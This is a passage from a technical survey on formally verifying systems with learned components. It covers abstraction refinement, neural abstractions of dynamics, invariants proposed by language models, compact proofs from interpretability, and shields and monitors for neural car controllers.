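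The next check succeeds. All three conditions are true at the start and every step keeps them true, so together they form an invariant. A slicer would have kept all four variables, because each can influence the speed, whereas this abstraction keeps only one yes-or-no fact about each of three of them. It doesn't record that the limit is 40, so the same proof works for any limit up to 50. If the limit were 60, the second counterexample would be real, because the driver could ask for 60 and the car would be going 60 two steps later.

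### When refinement does not stop

The same method does badly on the counter that starts at 0, adds 2 at each step and never equals 7. The first abstraction records only whether c = 7, so the checker raises a false alarm, a run that reaches 7 in one step. Only 5 leads to 7, so the method adds the condition c = 5. The next counterexample reaches 7 through 5, so the method adds c = 3, and later rounds add c = 1 and then c = −1.

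If c is an unbounded whole number, the method never stops. If c is a 32-bit counter, it wraps round, so the method would stop after about two billion rounds, with a separate condition for every odd number. The abstraction would then have 2,147,483,649 states, one more than the number of values the real counter takes, whereas an abstraction that tracks only parity needs two.

Refinement always stops on a finite system, because each round splits at least one abstract state. In the worst case, it continues until each abstract state contains a single concrete state, which rebuilds the original system. Neuron merging uses the same loop, and its worst case is the full network. On an infinite system, refinement may never stop.

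The counter causes trouble because each new condition chosen removes only the latest false alarm. A tool that also tried remainders would find "c is even" after the first round, but a single counterexample gives no reason to try them.

### Learning what one component may assume

A system often consists of two components, and the verifier wants to replace one with something simpler. Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu describe a way to learn the replacement. Suppose component M₁ manages files and fails if anyone closes a file before opening it, and M₂ is the program that uses M₁. The aim is to find an assumption A such that M₁ never fails in an environment that satisfies A, and M₂ satisfies A, which together prove that the system never fails. A is then a sound abstraction of M₂, and it is useful if it is much smaller than M₂.

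A learning algorithm called L* generates candidates for A. It first checks whether M₁ fails on particular sequences of actions, such as "open, close" (it doesn't) or "close" alone (it does). It builds a candidate from the results, and a model checker tests both conditions. If M₁ can fail under the candidate, the algorithm makes the candidate stricter. If M₂ can perform a sequence the candidate forbids, the checker tries that sequence on M₁. If M₁ fails, the system has a real fault. Otherwise, the algorithm relaxes the candidate.

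For finite components, the loop always ends, because in the worst case it reaches the weakest assumption, like the one derived earlier for the taxiing plane. For infinite components, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu propose combining the loop with predicate abstraction and refining both together.

### Fitting a neural network to known dynamics

Engineers usually use differential equations to describe physical systems, which change continuously. *Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2023) replaces these equations with a small neural network. In verification, a neural network is usually the concrete system, but here it is the simple model and the equations are the concrete system.

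One of their test cases is a tank with a steady inflow and a hole in the bottom, whose level x changes at the rate

dx/dt = 1.5 − √x.

The tank starts almost empty, with x at most 0.01, and the level must not reach 2 within two units of time.

The square root makes the equation awkward, but a network with a single neuron approximates it fairly well:

n(x) = 1/8 + x − (2/3)·relu(x − 1).

For any level from 0 to 4, n(x) differs from √x by at most 1/8. The abstraction is therefore

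dx/dt = 1.5 − n(x) + d,

where d may take any value between −1/8 and 1/8 at any moment. Every possible history of the real tank is also a history of the abstraction, because one can always choose d = n(x) − √x, which turns the second equation back into the first. The abstraction is therefore sound.

It is also easy to analyse, because n(x) consists of two straight lines. The level rises fastest if d is always 1/8, reaching about 1.39 after two units of time. So the real tank, which reaches about 1.30, is safe.

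I chose that network by hand. Abate and colleagues automate the choice with a loop of training and checking. Gradient descent fits a network to samples of the equation. A solver then searches the whole region for a state at which the error exceeds the permitted bound. If it finds one, the loop adds that state and others near it to the samples and resumes training. If it proves that no such state exists, the bound holds at every point of the region, including those not sampled. For example, suppose the samples for the tank were only x = 1 and x = 4. The line (x + 2)/3 fits both perfectly, but at x = 0 it is wrong by 2/3, so the solver would reject it.

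Larger networks divide the region into more pieces, each with linear dynamics. A tool called SpaceEx calculates which states the system can reach. The table compares the total time with that of Flow*, an established tool that works directly on the equations.

| System | Variables | Flow* | Neural abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 2 | 1.3 s | 215 s |
| Steam governor | 3 | 62 s | 219 s |
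| Nested exponential | 2 | No proof (errors grew too large) | 308 s |
| Water tank | 1 | Cannot handle it | 49 s |
| First system with a root | 2 | Cannot handle it | 19 s |
| Second system with a root | 2 | Cannot handle it | 59 s |

Flow* is much faster where it works. It fails on the last three systems because it relies on derivatives, and the slope of √x is infinite at x = 0. The network only has to stay close to the function itself, so the slope doesn't matter.

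Training also places the pieces better than a regular mesh does. For the steam governor, a mesh of 24 pieces had an error bound of 3.58, while networks with about 27 pieces had an average bound of 0.27.

The main limitation is size. None of these systems has more than three variables, and none of the networks in the table has more than 28 hidden neurons. The solver takes most of the time on the harder systems, including 194 of the 215 seconds for the jet engine. Training can also fail. With the smallest network for the nested exponential, only five of ten attempts reached the target accuracy within five minutes.

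*Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) aims to speed up checking by avoiding the slow solver. It approximates the equations locally by linear functions with a proven error bound, then uses bound propagation to check that the network stays close to them. One of its examples is a network with more than 100 outputs.

### Compressing a system with unknown dynamics

A solver can only check a network against written equations. *Scalable Formal Verification via Autoencoder Latent Space Abstraction* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2025) considers systems that have no written equations, only recorded pairs of a state and the state that followed it. These systems may also have too many variables for a grid, since ten intervals for each of 26 variables would give 10²⁶ cells.

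Their method trains a network, the encoder, to compress each state into two numbers, and builds the grid on those. The difficulty is that two states with the same code may have successors with different codes. Reed and colleagues illustrate this with a system that has two variables,

x' = x + y and y' = 0.1x − y,

and an encoder that keeps only the sum z = x + y. The next sum is 1.1x, which z alone doesn't determine. If z = 1, the state could be x = 1 and y = 0, so that the next z is 1.1, or it could be x = 0 and y = 1, so that the next z is 0. A sound abstraction has to allow for every possibility.

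The method therefore learns a set of possible next codes for each code. It uses Gaussian process regression, which estimates a function from samples, with a wider margin of error where there are few samples. It then adds a transition from each cell of the grid to every cell that the estimate, widened by its margin, can reach. A model checker then identifies the cells from which every run satisfies the requirement, such as reaching a goal without hitting an obstacle.

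Reed and colleagues prove that the result carries over to the original system if every cell has all the transitions it needs and the obstacles are in the right place on the grid. However, both conditions depend on samples.

To place an obstacle on the grid, the method encodes points sampled from it, draws the smallest convex shape around their codes, and widens that shape by a safety distance. The widened shape has a high probability of covering the whole obstacle, but this is not guaranteed. With more samples, a smaller safety distance gives the same probability.

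The margin of error for the transitions is valid only if there is a known limit on how quickly the next state can change as the current one does. The regression also has to distinguish states that share a code. It uses an extra, unobserved variable for this and fits a value of it to each data point. The margin is then valid only if these fitted values also belong to a suitable family of smooth functions, which cannot be confirmed from the data.

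| System | Compressed to | Result | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 variables | 2 | Proof for the whole region | About 14 minutes |
| 6 variables | 2 | Proof for the whole region, or for part of it with an obstacle added | Not reported |
| 26 variables, neural controller | 2 | Proof for a large part of the region | About an hour and a half |

The last system is a simulated robot that steers around obstacles towards a goal. Its controller reads the direction of the goal and 24 distances measured by a laser scanner. Encoding the regions and learning the model took about 14 minutes, building the first abstraction took another 12, and ten rounds of refinement took an hour, all on one desktop computer. Each run of the model checker took less than a second.

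Reed and colleagues say that their method scales "without loss of rigor", which is too strong for this robot. Its distance readings jump whenever the edge of an obstacle comes into view, so the dynamics are not smooth and the margin of error does not strictly apply. They acknowledge this and say that they verify a set of continuous functions that captures the jumps. That may well be a good approximation, and the simulated runs they show from the verified cells did reach the goal, but a few runs are only a weak test of it.

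The example with 26 variables is also easier than it sounds, because once the obstacles and goal are fixed, the two coordinates of the robot's position on the floor determine all of its readings. The limits on finite abstractions still apply to systems whose variables are independent, such as the twelve-variable drone. The three-variable example is a fairer test because all three variables matter, though its dynamics are simple and every run converges towards the goal.

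False alarms were common when Reed and colleagues added an obstacle to the six-variable system. About 40% of the runs they simulated from the cells marked as failing hit the obstacle, and the rest reached the goal safely.

### Invariants proposed by language models

An ordinary program's text defines every possible step, so a verifier can check a proposed abstraction completely. This makes it safe to take proposals from an unreliable source such as a language model. Most of the research concerns loop invariants.

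An invariant is useful only if it implies the claim. For the counter, "c is at least 0" is an invariant if c is an ordinary whole number, but it doesn't imply that c is never 7. A language model can easily propose invariants that are true but too weak to prove the claim.

Reported success rates vary enormously with the task:

- Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin (2025), in *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing*, found that the best success rate was 78% for generating an invariant and 16% for repairing a wrong one.
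- *Loop Invariant Generation* (2025) reports 100% on Code2Inv, an established benchmark. Its system alternates between a reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, and a solver that checks each proposal.
- *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports correct invariants for every program in a set called TestDafny110, which includes arrays and nested loops.

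The last of these also cites an earlier experiment in which the success rate depended heavily on whether success meant finding valid invariants or verifying the program. GPT-3.5 produced valid invariants for 75 of 106 C programs, but these were enough to verify only 22 programs with one tool and 36 with another.

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured usefulness directly in *Quokka*. They collected 866 C programs from the software verification competition, averaging 52 lines, and asked nine language models for one invariant per program. A conventional verifier, UAutomizer, then checked at the same time whether the proposed condition is true in every run and whether the claim holds if one assumes the condition. If both checks succeed, the claim is proved. If the claim fails even under the assumption, the claim is false whether or not the condition is true, because an assumption can only remove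 runs. In all other cases the attempt is inconclusive.

The strongest model, GPT-5.2, gave an invariant that UAutomizer could verify for 710 programs, or 82%, and the weakest did so for 342. But UAutomizer can find invariants on its own, and it had already solved almost all of these programs without help. GPT-5.2's proposals let it solve 21 more programs with a limit of 60 seconds per program, and one more with a limit of 500 seconds. Taking the best of eight proposals raised these gains to 25 and three.

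Wei and colleagues examined 50 of the attempts that ran out of time:

| What the language model had proposed | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The original claim, word for word | 19 |
| Something trivial, such as a simple bound | 9 |
| A false condition | 7 |
| A correct condition, but the claim itself was false | 6 |
| A strong, useful invariant that was still too hard to check | 5 |
| Nearly the original claim | 4 |

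Only seven of the 50 proposals were false, but another 32 were true or plausible and of little or no use to the verifier.

Language models did help on a separate set of programs that UAutomizer could not solve in ten minutes. GPT-5.2's invariants led to 24 proofs or refutations there, most of them within 30 seconds. Refinement from counterexamples may never find an invariant such as "x leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7", which Wei and colleagues use as their example. GPT-5.2 is no longer current, and newer models in this study generally did better than older ones.

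### Proofs from an understanding of the network

Another place to look for an abstraction is inside a trained neural network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what algorithm the network has learned. If they succeed, a proof can use that algorithm as a much simpler description of the network.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 very small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right for 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs. The researchers wanted to prove a lower bound on that accuracy without testing every input.

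The networks use a simple method. Attention gives each number a weight that grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each unit of size, so a 50 gets about 3.4 times the weight of a 49 and over 200,000 times the weight of a 40. The network then copies whatever it attends to, and its other parts make little difference.

The first shortcut uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Suppose the input is 12, 40, 7, 33. The effect of having both 12 and 7 in the input lies between the effects of having just one or the other. So if the network is right on inputs made up of 40, 33 and 12, and on inputs made up of 40, 33 and 7, it is also right on the original. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers.

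Shorter proofs rely on the interpretation. They treat attention as depending only on the size of each number, and assume that the remaining error could take its worst possible value. If that error could change the answer for an input, they count the answer as wrong.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| At most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
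| Also use the interpretation of attention | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| Same, without one refinement of the bounds | About 2 million | 34.9% |

The first shortcut is a good tradeoff because it makes the proof about four million times shorter and loses less than five percentage points. The next makes the proof another 16 times shorter but loses 25 points.

The refinement in the last row tightens bounds that are loose because parts of a network share a variable. Suppose that y and z are between 0 and 1, and one part of a network contributes y while another contributes −y + 0.1z. Bounding the parts separately gives a minimum of −1, because this lets y be 0 in the first part and 1 in the second. The true minimum is 0. Gross and colleagues move the average of the second part over all z, −y + 0.05, into the first part, where y cancels out. Bounding the parts separately then gives the exact minimum.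 The ranges for the water tank failed for the same reason, and combining the variables fixed them too.

A wrong interpretation produces a weak bound, not a false one, because the proof allows for everything the interpretation leaves out. Gross and colleagues found that among proofs of similar length, the bound was tighter for networks that fitted the interpretation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of networks, and cites two follow-up studies.

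Gross and colleagues call the obstacle to larger networks "compounding structureless noise". The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. Replacing the product with a simple approximation leaves one small error, but replacing each matrix separately leaves four, and a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the proven accuracy worthless. Real errors mostly cancel out, but a short proof can't use this fact without a short explanation of why they do, and there may not be one. A model with dozens of layers would have far more errors to combine.

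The task was also unusually easy to specify. Everyone agrees what the largest of four numbers is, and the proofs assume that all inputs are equally likely. When a language model answers questions, people don't always agree on the right answer, and some inputs are more likely than others.

### Certified or only tested

The methods differ in what happens if the search produces a bad candidate.

| Method | Where the candidate comes from | What checks it |
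|---|---|---|
| Counterexample-guided refinement | Conditions that rule out earlier false alarms | Nothing further, since each abstraction is sound by construction |
| Neural abstraction | Training on samples of known equations | A solver that covers every state in the region |
| Latent-space abstraction | Training on recorded data | Error margins that depend on samples and on assumptions about smoothness |
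| Invariants from language models | A guess by the model | A verifier that covers every run of the program |
| Compact proofs | A person's interpretation of the network | A calculation from the weights that assumes the worst about the rest |

In four of the five methods, a bad candidate wastes time or weakens the result, but it can't make a false claim provable unless the checker has a bug. Latent-space abstraction is the exception. If the dynamics are less smooth than Reed and colleagues assume, the grid may lack a transition that the real system can take, and the model checker would then report a proof with no warning of the error. Their problem is also harder, because the other methods start from a complete description of the system (a program, a set of equations or a list of weights).

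## Limiting a learning component and checking the model in use

The methods so far are attempts to describe what a learned component does, by bounding its neurons' values, measuring its errors or working out its algorithm. Engineers can instead limit what the component may do. They first prove that a set of actions is safe in a simple model of how the machine moves, then restrict the learned controller to those actions. The proof about the motion does not involve the network, so it is the same whatever the network's size.

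### Leaving room to brake

Suppose one car follows another along a single lane, both at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car's controller chooses an action at least once a second, and the car's brakes can always slow it at a rate of at least 5 m/s². The front car may brake at up to 8 m/s².

A car that brakes from speed v at a rate b travels v²/(2b) metres before it stops. The car behind needs 40 metres and the car in front needs 25, so if both brake now, the gap shrinks by 15 metres. If the car behind keeps its speed for a second before braking, it travels another 20 metres. If it accelerates at 5 m/s² instead, it covers 22.5 metres in that second, reaches 25 m/s and then needs 62.5 metres to stop.

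| Action for the next second | Distance until the car stops | Gap required |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 40 m | More than 15 m |
| Keep the same speed | 60 m | More than 35 m |
| Accelerate | 85 m | More than 60 m |

The invariant is that the gap is long enough for the car to brake safely from its current speed. Whenever this holds, the car may brake, and every permitted action keeps the invariant true until the next decision, whatever the car in front does. The cars therefore never collide, however long the trip. For example, with a gap of 50 metres, the car may keep its speed. If the car in front then brakes as hard as it can, the gap after one second is 46 metres, and the car needs only 31 metres to brake safely.

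The model in this proof is an abstraction of the whole loop, in which the controller may pick any permitted action at any time. It includes every run of the real car if the network takes only permitted actions and the cars move as the model allows. Engineers can prove or enforce the first condition, but they must check the second by observing real cars.

### Checking each action

The simplest way to enforce the limits is to check every action before the car carries it out. Suppose the gap is 50 metres, and the network ranks accelerating first, keeping the same speed second and braking third. Accelerating needs a gap of 60 metres, so it isn't permitted. A monitor rejects it and switches to a fixed fallback, which here is braking. A shield takes the first permitted action on the network's list, so the car keeps its speed. Neither requires any information about the inside of the network.

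### Proving in advance that the network obeys

A proof in advance would make the run-time check unnecessary. One way to get one is to calculate every state that the whole loop of car, sensors and network can reach over time. Errors in the calculation build up, so this works only for short runs. *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* (Mitsch) puts the practical limit at a few seconds, so such a proof covers little of a flight of several hours.

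Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, got round this by dividing the drive into short pieces. Their simulated racing car steers by laser scanner along a track 1.5 metres wide. The track consists of five kinds of segment: straights, and left and right turns of 90 or 120 degrees. Each kind is a driving mode with its own controller, although some modes share a network. For each mode, they proved two things:

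1. A car that enters the segment within a certain region reaches the exit region without touching a wall.
2. The exit region fits inside the entry region of every segment that could come next.

By induction, the car is safe on any track made of these segments, in any order. A separate network recognises which kind of segment the car is in, and the proof allows for its mistakes. The division also made training easier. Single networks trained on a whole track never completed a safe lap, even with four times as many neurons per layer.

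The regions were tiny. The computed entry region was eight centimetres wide, with a heading range of about a third of a degree and a single permitted speed. The proof also took a lot of computing time, largely because a real controller reads its sensors at intervals. If it reads them every tenth of a second, the car may travel 24 centimetres into a segment before the controller detects the change. Without this delay, each kind of turn took 20 separate calculations, averaging two to three hours each. With it, each kind took 1,000 calculations, averaging six to twelve hours each. The total for the four turns rose from about 200 hours to about 36,500, spread over a machine with 80 cores.

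Ivanov and colleagues mention a possible shortcut, finding a property of the network alone that makes the whole loop safe. They considered this hard in general because it amounts to finding an invariant of the loop. For the two cars, however, the invariant is already known: the gap is long enough for braking. It is enough to prove that the network chooses a permitted action in every state where this holds. The proof concerns a single decision, so the verifier doesn't have to follow the car through time.

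Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) turned this into a general method in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. The method starts from a set of permitted actions already proved safe and derives the property that the network must satisfy. If a network verifier proves this property, the loop is safe for unlimited time. The property captures the safety of the physical system because it comes from a proof about the system's motion. This answers Sun and colleagues' objection that input-output properties do not capture such safety.

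Stopping distance depends on the square of speed, but most neural network verifiers can handle only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore start with linear approximations, then apply exact reasoning to the regions where a violation still looks possible. On a benchmark for aircraft that avoid each other by climbing or descending, they proved some scenarios safe for unlimited time and found all the unsafe regions in others.

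### A neural controller on a simulated highway

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) tries monitoring, shielding and proof in advance on the same problem, a driving challenge set for a conference. KeYmaera X is a proof assistant for systems that combine a computer's discrete steps with continuous motion.

Their model has two cars in one lane. The other car may change its acceleration at any moment, within fixed limits, and the controlled car reacts within T seconds. If the other car is in front, the permitted actions are worked out as in the braking example. If it is behind, the fallback is to accelerate away. Prebet and colleagues proved that the cars never collide if a collision is avoidable at the start. Reaction times, braking rates and the speed limit are symbols in the proof, so it holds for any reasonable values. But the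 theorem covers only one other car. With one car close in front and another close behind, the two fallbacks would conflict.

They then trained a network with two layers of 256 neurons to choose between braking, keeping its speed and accelerating. They tested it alone, with a monitor and with a shield, in 1,000 simulated runs for each kind of traffic. The reward is the score that the network learned to maximise. Prebet and colleagues give these results:

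| Traffic | Network alone | With monitor | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulated traffic | No crashes, reward 17.63 | No crashes, reward 16.72 | No crashes, reward 17.63 |
| Front car brakes hard | 99.6% crashes, reward 5.44 | No crashes, reward 16.47 | No crashes, reward 16.47 |

The network looked perfect in ordinary traffic. But when the verifier examined every possible state with one car in front, it found 14,917 regions in which the network chose a forbidden action. Simulations from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all of which braking would have prevented. They produced 3,593 crashes when the front car made an emergency stop. The thousand test runs had probably started from only a small share of the possible states.

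Prebet and colleagues then improved the training. They let other cars start emergency stops at random, began most runs from states where a crash was avoidable, and used a much smaller network, with two layers of 16 neurons. The new network had no crashes in 1,000 runs behind a braking car, but the verifier still found 11,059 unsafe regions, which led to 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 with a braking car. This time the check covered up to four other cars, so these totals don't show that the smaller network was worse.

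So neither network passed the proof in advance. The study is good evidence that such a proof can expose faults that testing misses, and that a shield can prevent crashes with little downside. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces a controller that can be certified.

### The gap between the model and the simulator

Some of the trouble came from the simulator, which differed from the written specification in several ways:

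- In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. In the simulator's original settings, it lowered a target speed by 5 m/s. A car doing 10 m/s with a target of 20 would "brake" to a target of 15, and so speed up. Prebet and colleagues had to change this setting and train new networks before they could apply their proof.
- The specification allows the front car to brake hard at any time. The simulator's traffic followed a model designed for studying congestion, in which cars rarely do so, and the network had little chance to learn from it.
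- In the specification, cars move continuously. The simulator moves them in short steps.

The steps caused crashes that should have been impossible. In 181 runs with ordinary traffic and 40 with a braking car, the controlled car crashed even though it made an emergency stop from a state that is safe according to the proof. For example, suppose a simulator moves a car at its old speed for a tenth of a second before reducing the speed. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² from 20 m/s then takes 41 metres to stop instead of 40, and hits an obstacle 40.5 metres away. With steps of a hundredth of a second, it stops after 40.1 metres. Smaller steps also removed the impossible crashes in the study, but almost all of the crashes caused by the network remained.

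The mismatch also weakens the results for the shield. The shield should normally act only if it finds that the surroundings are behaving as they do in the model, but in this simulator that check would have turned it off in most situations. Prebet and colleagues relaxed the check so that it tested only whether a crash was still avoidable. The absence of crashes in 1,000 runs is a good test result, but the proof doesn't strictly cover this simulator, which breaks the proof's assumptions.

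They conclude that the simulator, in its present form, is not a reliable basis for training safe controllers. They treated the specification as correct but admit that this is not always justified. In other projects, the simulator may be closer to reality than the model is.

### Networks that go on learning

A proof made before deployment holds for one set of weights, so it no longer applies if further training changes them. In ordinary software, a change usually affects a small part of the program, and the old proof of a property still holds if the change lies outside the slice for that property both before and after the edit. But training usually changes weights throughout the network.

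Monitors and shields avoid the problem because their limits come from the model of the motion. They work with any network weights, and a shield can stay on during training. A retrained network may reach the limits more often, but it can't exceed them.

If the network has to run without a shield, engineers can restrict its weights to fixed ranges. Suppose a controller outputs w₂·relu(w₁·z), where the reading z lies between 0 and 2, and the output must not exceed 3. If w₁ stays between 0 and 1.2 and w₂ between 0 and 1.25, the output is at most 1.2 × 1.25 × 2 = 3. Any weights that training produces within these ranges are then safe without a new proof. The ranges also exclude some safe weights, such as w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 3, which also keep the output at or below 3.

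*SafeAdapt* (2026) uses this idea to let a trained controller adapt to a new task. Given a rule that marks certain actions as unsafe in certain states, it certifies a region of weights within which the controller satisfies the rule. The guarantee covers the original task, so dangers that arise only in the new task need a separate rule. Simple interval bounds become looser as networks get deeper, which shrinks the region the method can certify.

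Engineers can also leave training unrestricted and repeat the proof afterwards. If the proof fails, the unsafe regions show what to repair. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) repeats this cycle until a proof succeeds. One of its baselines retrains the controller on its failures, mixed with examples of its earlier safe behaviour so that the repair changes little else. The paper's own method was faster and changed the controller's behaviour less. Another technique adds a small patch to the network for the unsafe regions. Its changes were even smaller, but the verifier could not process the patched network, so the repair was not proved safe.

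*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) makes verification part of training. At each iteration, the method estimates which states the system can reach and how each weight affects that estimate. Training can then adjust the weights to make the controller easier to prove safe.

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that reuses parts of the old proof. IVAN works with verifiers that split a problem into cases, and it records which splits were useful. For example, proving that the earlier network relu(x) − relu(x − 1) never exceeds 1.2 takes three calculations, one for the whole range of x and one for each side of the split at x = 0. If retraining changes the network to relu(x) − 0.98·relu(x − 1), IVAN can start with the two cases, which takes only two calculations. It recomputes both bounds for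 the new weights, so it can't carry over a result that is no longer true.

For image classifiers, IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as verifying the new network from scratch, and for the ACAS Xu networks it was 3.8 times as fast. The largest speedup was 43 times. The new network must have the same structure as the old one, and the old splits are most likely to suit it if the weights have changed only slightly.

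These speedups help a company that updates its cars every few months. But even at 3.8 times the speed, a ten-hour proof takes more than two and a half hours, which is too slow for a car that learns continuously. Engineers need a shield or a certified range of weights for such a car.

*Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) points to another form of reuse, in which methods analyse the difference between two similar networks directly. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reports speedups of up to 1.9 times from reusing work across a series of related questions about one network. Its method records combinations of active and inactive neurons that cannot occur. Retraining may make those combinations possible, so the records don't carry over to the new network.

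### When an assumption fails

A proof about the network is of little use if the car doesn't move as the model assumes. Mitsch recommends checking the car's motion against the model while the system runs, with monitors derived from the same model as the proof. In the braking example, a monitor can compare each new reading with what the model allows. If the car in front slows from 20 to 10 m/s in one second, it has braked harder than the model's limit of 8 m/s². If the controlled car brakes fully and loses only 4 m/s in a second, the road is probably slippery.

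But the fallback may depend on the assumption that has just failed. Braking at 4 m/s², the car needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so it needs a gap of more than 25 metres instead of 15. If it starts braking with a gap of 18 metres, it may still crash even though the monitor correctly reports weak brakes.

An earlier warning would help. Since the highway proof holds for any braking rate, a car could switch to more cautious limits when the temperature approaches freezing. If the car can count on braking at only 3 m/s², it needs a gap of about 42 metres to brake safely from 20 m/s. A car that is 36 metres behind when the temperature drops has no guarantee of safety until it has increased the gap or slowed down.

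Some machines have no good fallback. A plane in the air, for example, cannot stop the way a taxiing plane can. This is one of the main arguments for proving in advance that a network stays within its limits, since its outputs would then never make a fallback necessary. The machine would still need one if its surroundings departed from the model used in the proof.

Cautious limits also block useful actions. If the car in front never braked harder than 5 m/s², the car behind could keep its speed with a gap of 20 metres instead of 35. The extra 15 metres protect against harder braking, which is rare, and in busy traffic another driver may well pull into them. In the highway study, the monitor reduced the network's reward by about 5% in ordinary traffic, while the shield caused no measurable reduction because it could choose a milder action than braking.

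Frequent interventions are undesirable, so Mitsch suggests rewarding the network during training for keeping a safety margin. He also proposes comparing the margins in training with those on the road. If a car that kept ten metres to spare in the simulator keeps only two in real traffic, its surroundings may differ from those it was trained in, even if no monitor has raised an alarm. Mitsch presents this as a challenge for future research and reports no experiments.

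### What a reviewer should check

A reviewer can begin by comparing the model with logs of the real system. The model should have a transition from each log entry to the next. If any is missing, the model is not a sound abstraction. The highway simulator would have failed this test because it occasionally produced speeds outside the permitted range. Passing is weaker evidence because logs seldom contain rare events. For example, a model that leaves out emergency stops could still match months of logs if none occurred in that time.

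The next step is to list every assumption in the proof and how the system checks it in use. Timing is easy to check with a clock, but sensor accuracy is harder. A monitor that reads a faulty sensor will not detect the fault, so the proof needs a second sensor or an error model for the perception system. Some assumptions are easy to miss. When Prebet and colleagues verified the small network with several cars ahead, they assumed that each of those cars was slower than the one in front of it, but in a queue that is braking from the front, each car is faster than the one in front.

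The reviewer should also check whether the property could hold trivially. In KeYmaera X, an equation of motion comes with a condition, such as a speed between zero and the limit, and the model excludes any motion that breaks it. The conditions in the highway model concern only time and speed. If someone added the condition that the gap is positive, no run could contain a collision, and the proof would succeed for any controller. A good test is to try to prove something that should be false, such as that the gap never falls below 100 metres. If the proof succeeds, the model contains a mistake. It also helps to confirm that the permitted actions let the car make progress, since a car that stays parked would also avoid hitting the car in front.

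Finally, the reviewer should have the engineers deliberately break each assumption, in a simulator or on a test track, and measure how long the fallback takes to work. If the fallback is a human driver, the calculation should include the driver's reaction time. At 20 m/s, a driver who needs three seconds to take over adds 60 metres to the 15 needed for braking, so the car would have to stay more than 75 metres behind the one in front.

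## Proposals for verifying whole AI systems

The braking proof needed only a model of two cars. An AI system that drives through a city or gives medical advice affects far more, and nobody has a model of all of it. Several groups have still proposed ways to verify whole AI systems. The proposals differ mainly in whether they abstract the learned component, the system's decisions, or the world around it.

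### Assumptions that the system can check

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) identify five challenges: modelling the environment, specifying the property, modelling components that learn, building tools that are fast enough, and designing systems that are correct by construction. For the second, they recommend specifying the whole vehicle's behaviour instead of the network's, as Hsieh and colleagues later did for lane keeping.

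The environment is harder to model. Engineers verifying a device driver can usually assume its environment may do anything within a few stated limits. Seshia and colleagues argue that for rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter, and that a model allowing almost anything would raise too many false alarms to be useful.

They therefore propose working backwards from the property to find assumptions about the environment that guarantee it and that the system can check while it runs. The weakest assumptions that guarantee the property, like those Păsăreanu and colleagues derived for the taxiing plane, would be ideal, but they may be impossible to check. For example, a car following another needs its brakes to work well enough when it uses them, and no sensor can confirm that in advance. Sensors can confirm that the road is dry and the temperature is above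 freezing, but this assumption is stronger and rules out many cold days on which the brakes would have worked.

Seshia and colleagues had extracted such assumptions only in simple cases, and the taxiing plane is still a simple case because it moves predictably. The method also covers only variables in the model, so if the designers forgot about ice, none of the assumptions will include it and no monitor will check for it.

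### Explanations as a source of abstractions

For the learned component, Seshia and colleagues propose combining automatic abstraction with explanation. The abstraction should record how uncertain the network's behaviour is. One suitable model is a convex Markov decision process, in which a transition can have a range of probabilities instead of a single one. In the runway example, the probability that the network reports the wrong side could be anywhere in its confidence interval, and a model checker would use the worst value.

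The learned component itself would explain each prediction in a form the verifier can use. Suppose a network estimates that the car ahead is 45 metres away because it is 40 pixels wide in the image. If an object one metre wide appears 1,000 pixels wide from one metre away, the distance to the car is 1,000 times its real width divided by 40. A car 1.8 metres wide is 45 metres away. If cars are between 1.6 and 2 metres wide, the true distance is between 40 and 50 metres. The verifier could replace the network with this formula and its margin of error, without estimating an error rate from thousands of labelled images.

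This works only if the network relies on the stated reason. If it relies instead on how high the car appears in the image, it may fail on a hill, and the formula will not reveal this. The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing for everything an explanation leaves out, but only for very small networks.

In this agenda, algorithms would find most of the abstractions, and designers would choose the variables. Error models, network verifiers and monitors already provide parts of it for narrow tasks. A later version, from 2022, has 15 principles. One is to divide a system into components automatically and infer what each may assume about the others, because many learned components have no specification of their own.

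### Reactions, rules and principles

Fisher and colleagues approach the problem through certification, in which an independent body checks that a system complies with regulations. Their framework divides an autonomous system into three layers. The reactions layer handles immediate control, such as keeping a car in its lane. The rules layer applies explicit rules, such as traffic law, and the principles layer handles cases where the rules conflict or don't fit.

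Each layer can have its own verification method. The reactions layer needs methods that can handle continuous motion and, often, neural networks. Engineers can write the rules layer as an agent program and use a model checker to examine all its decisions, as Winikoff and colleagues did with the cruise control.

The abstractions this framework needs are at the boundaries between layers. In the cruise control, the single belief that the car is safe stands for all the distances and speeds the sensors measure. A proof about the rules applies to the real car only if the layer below sets that belief correctly, and engineers have to define "safe" in metres and seconds before anyone can test whether it does.

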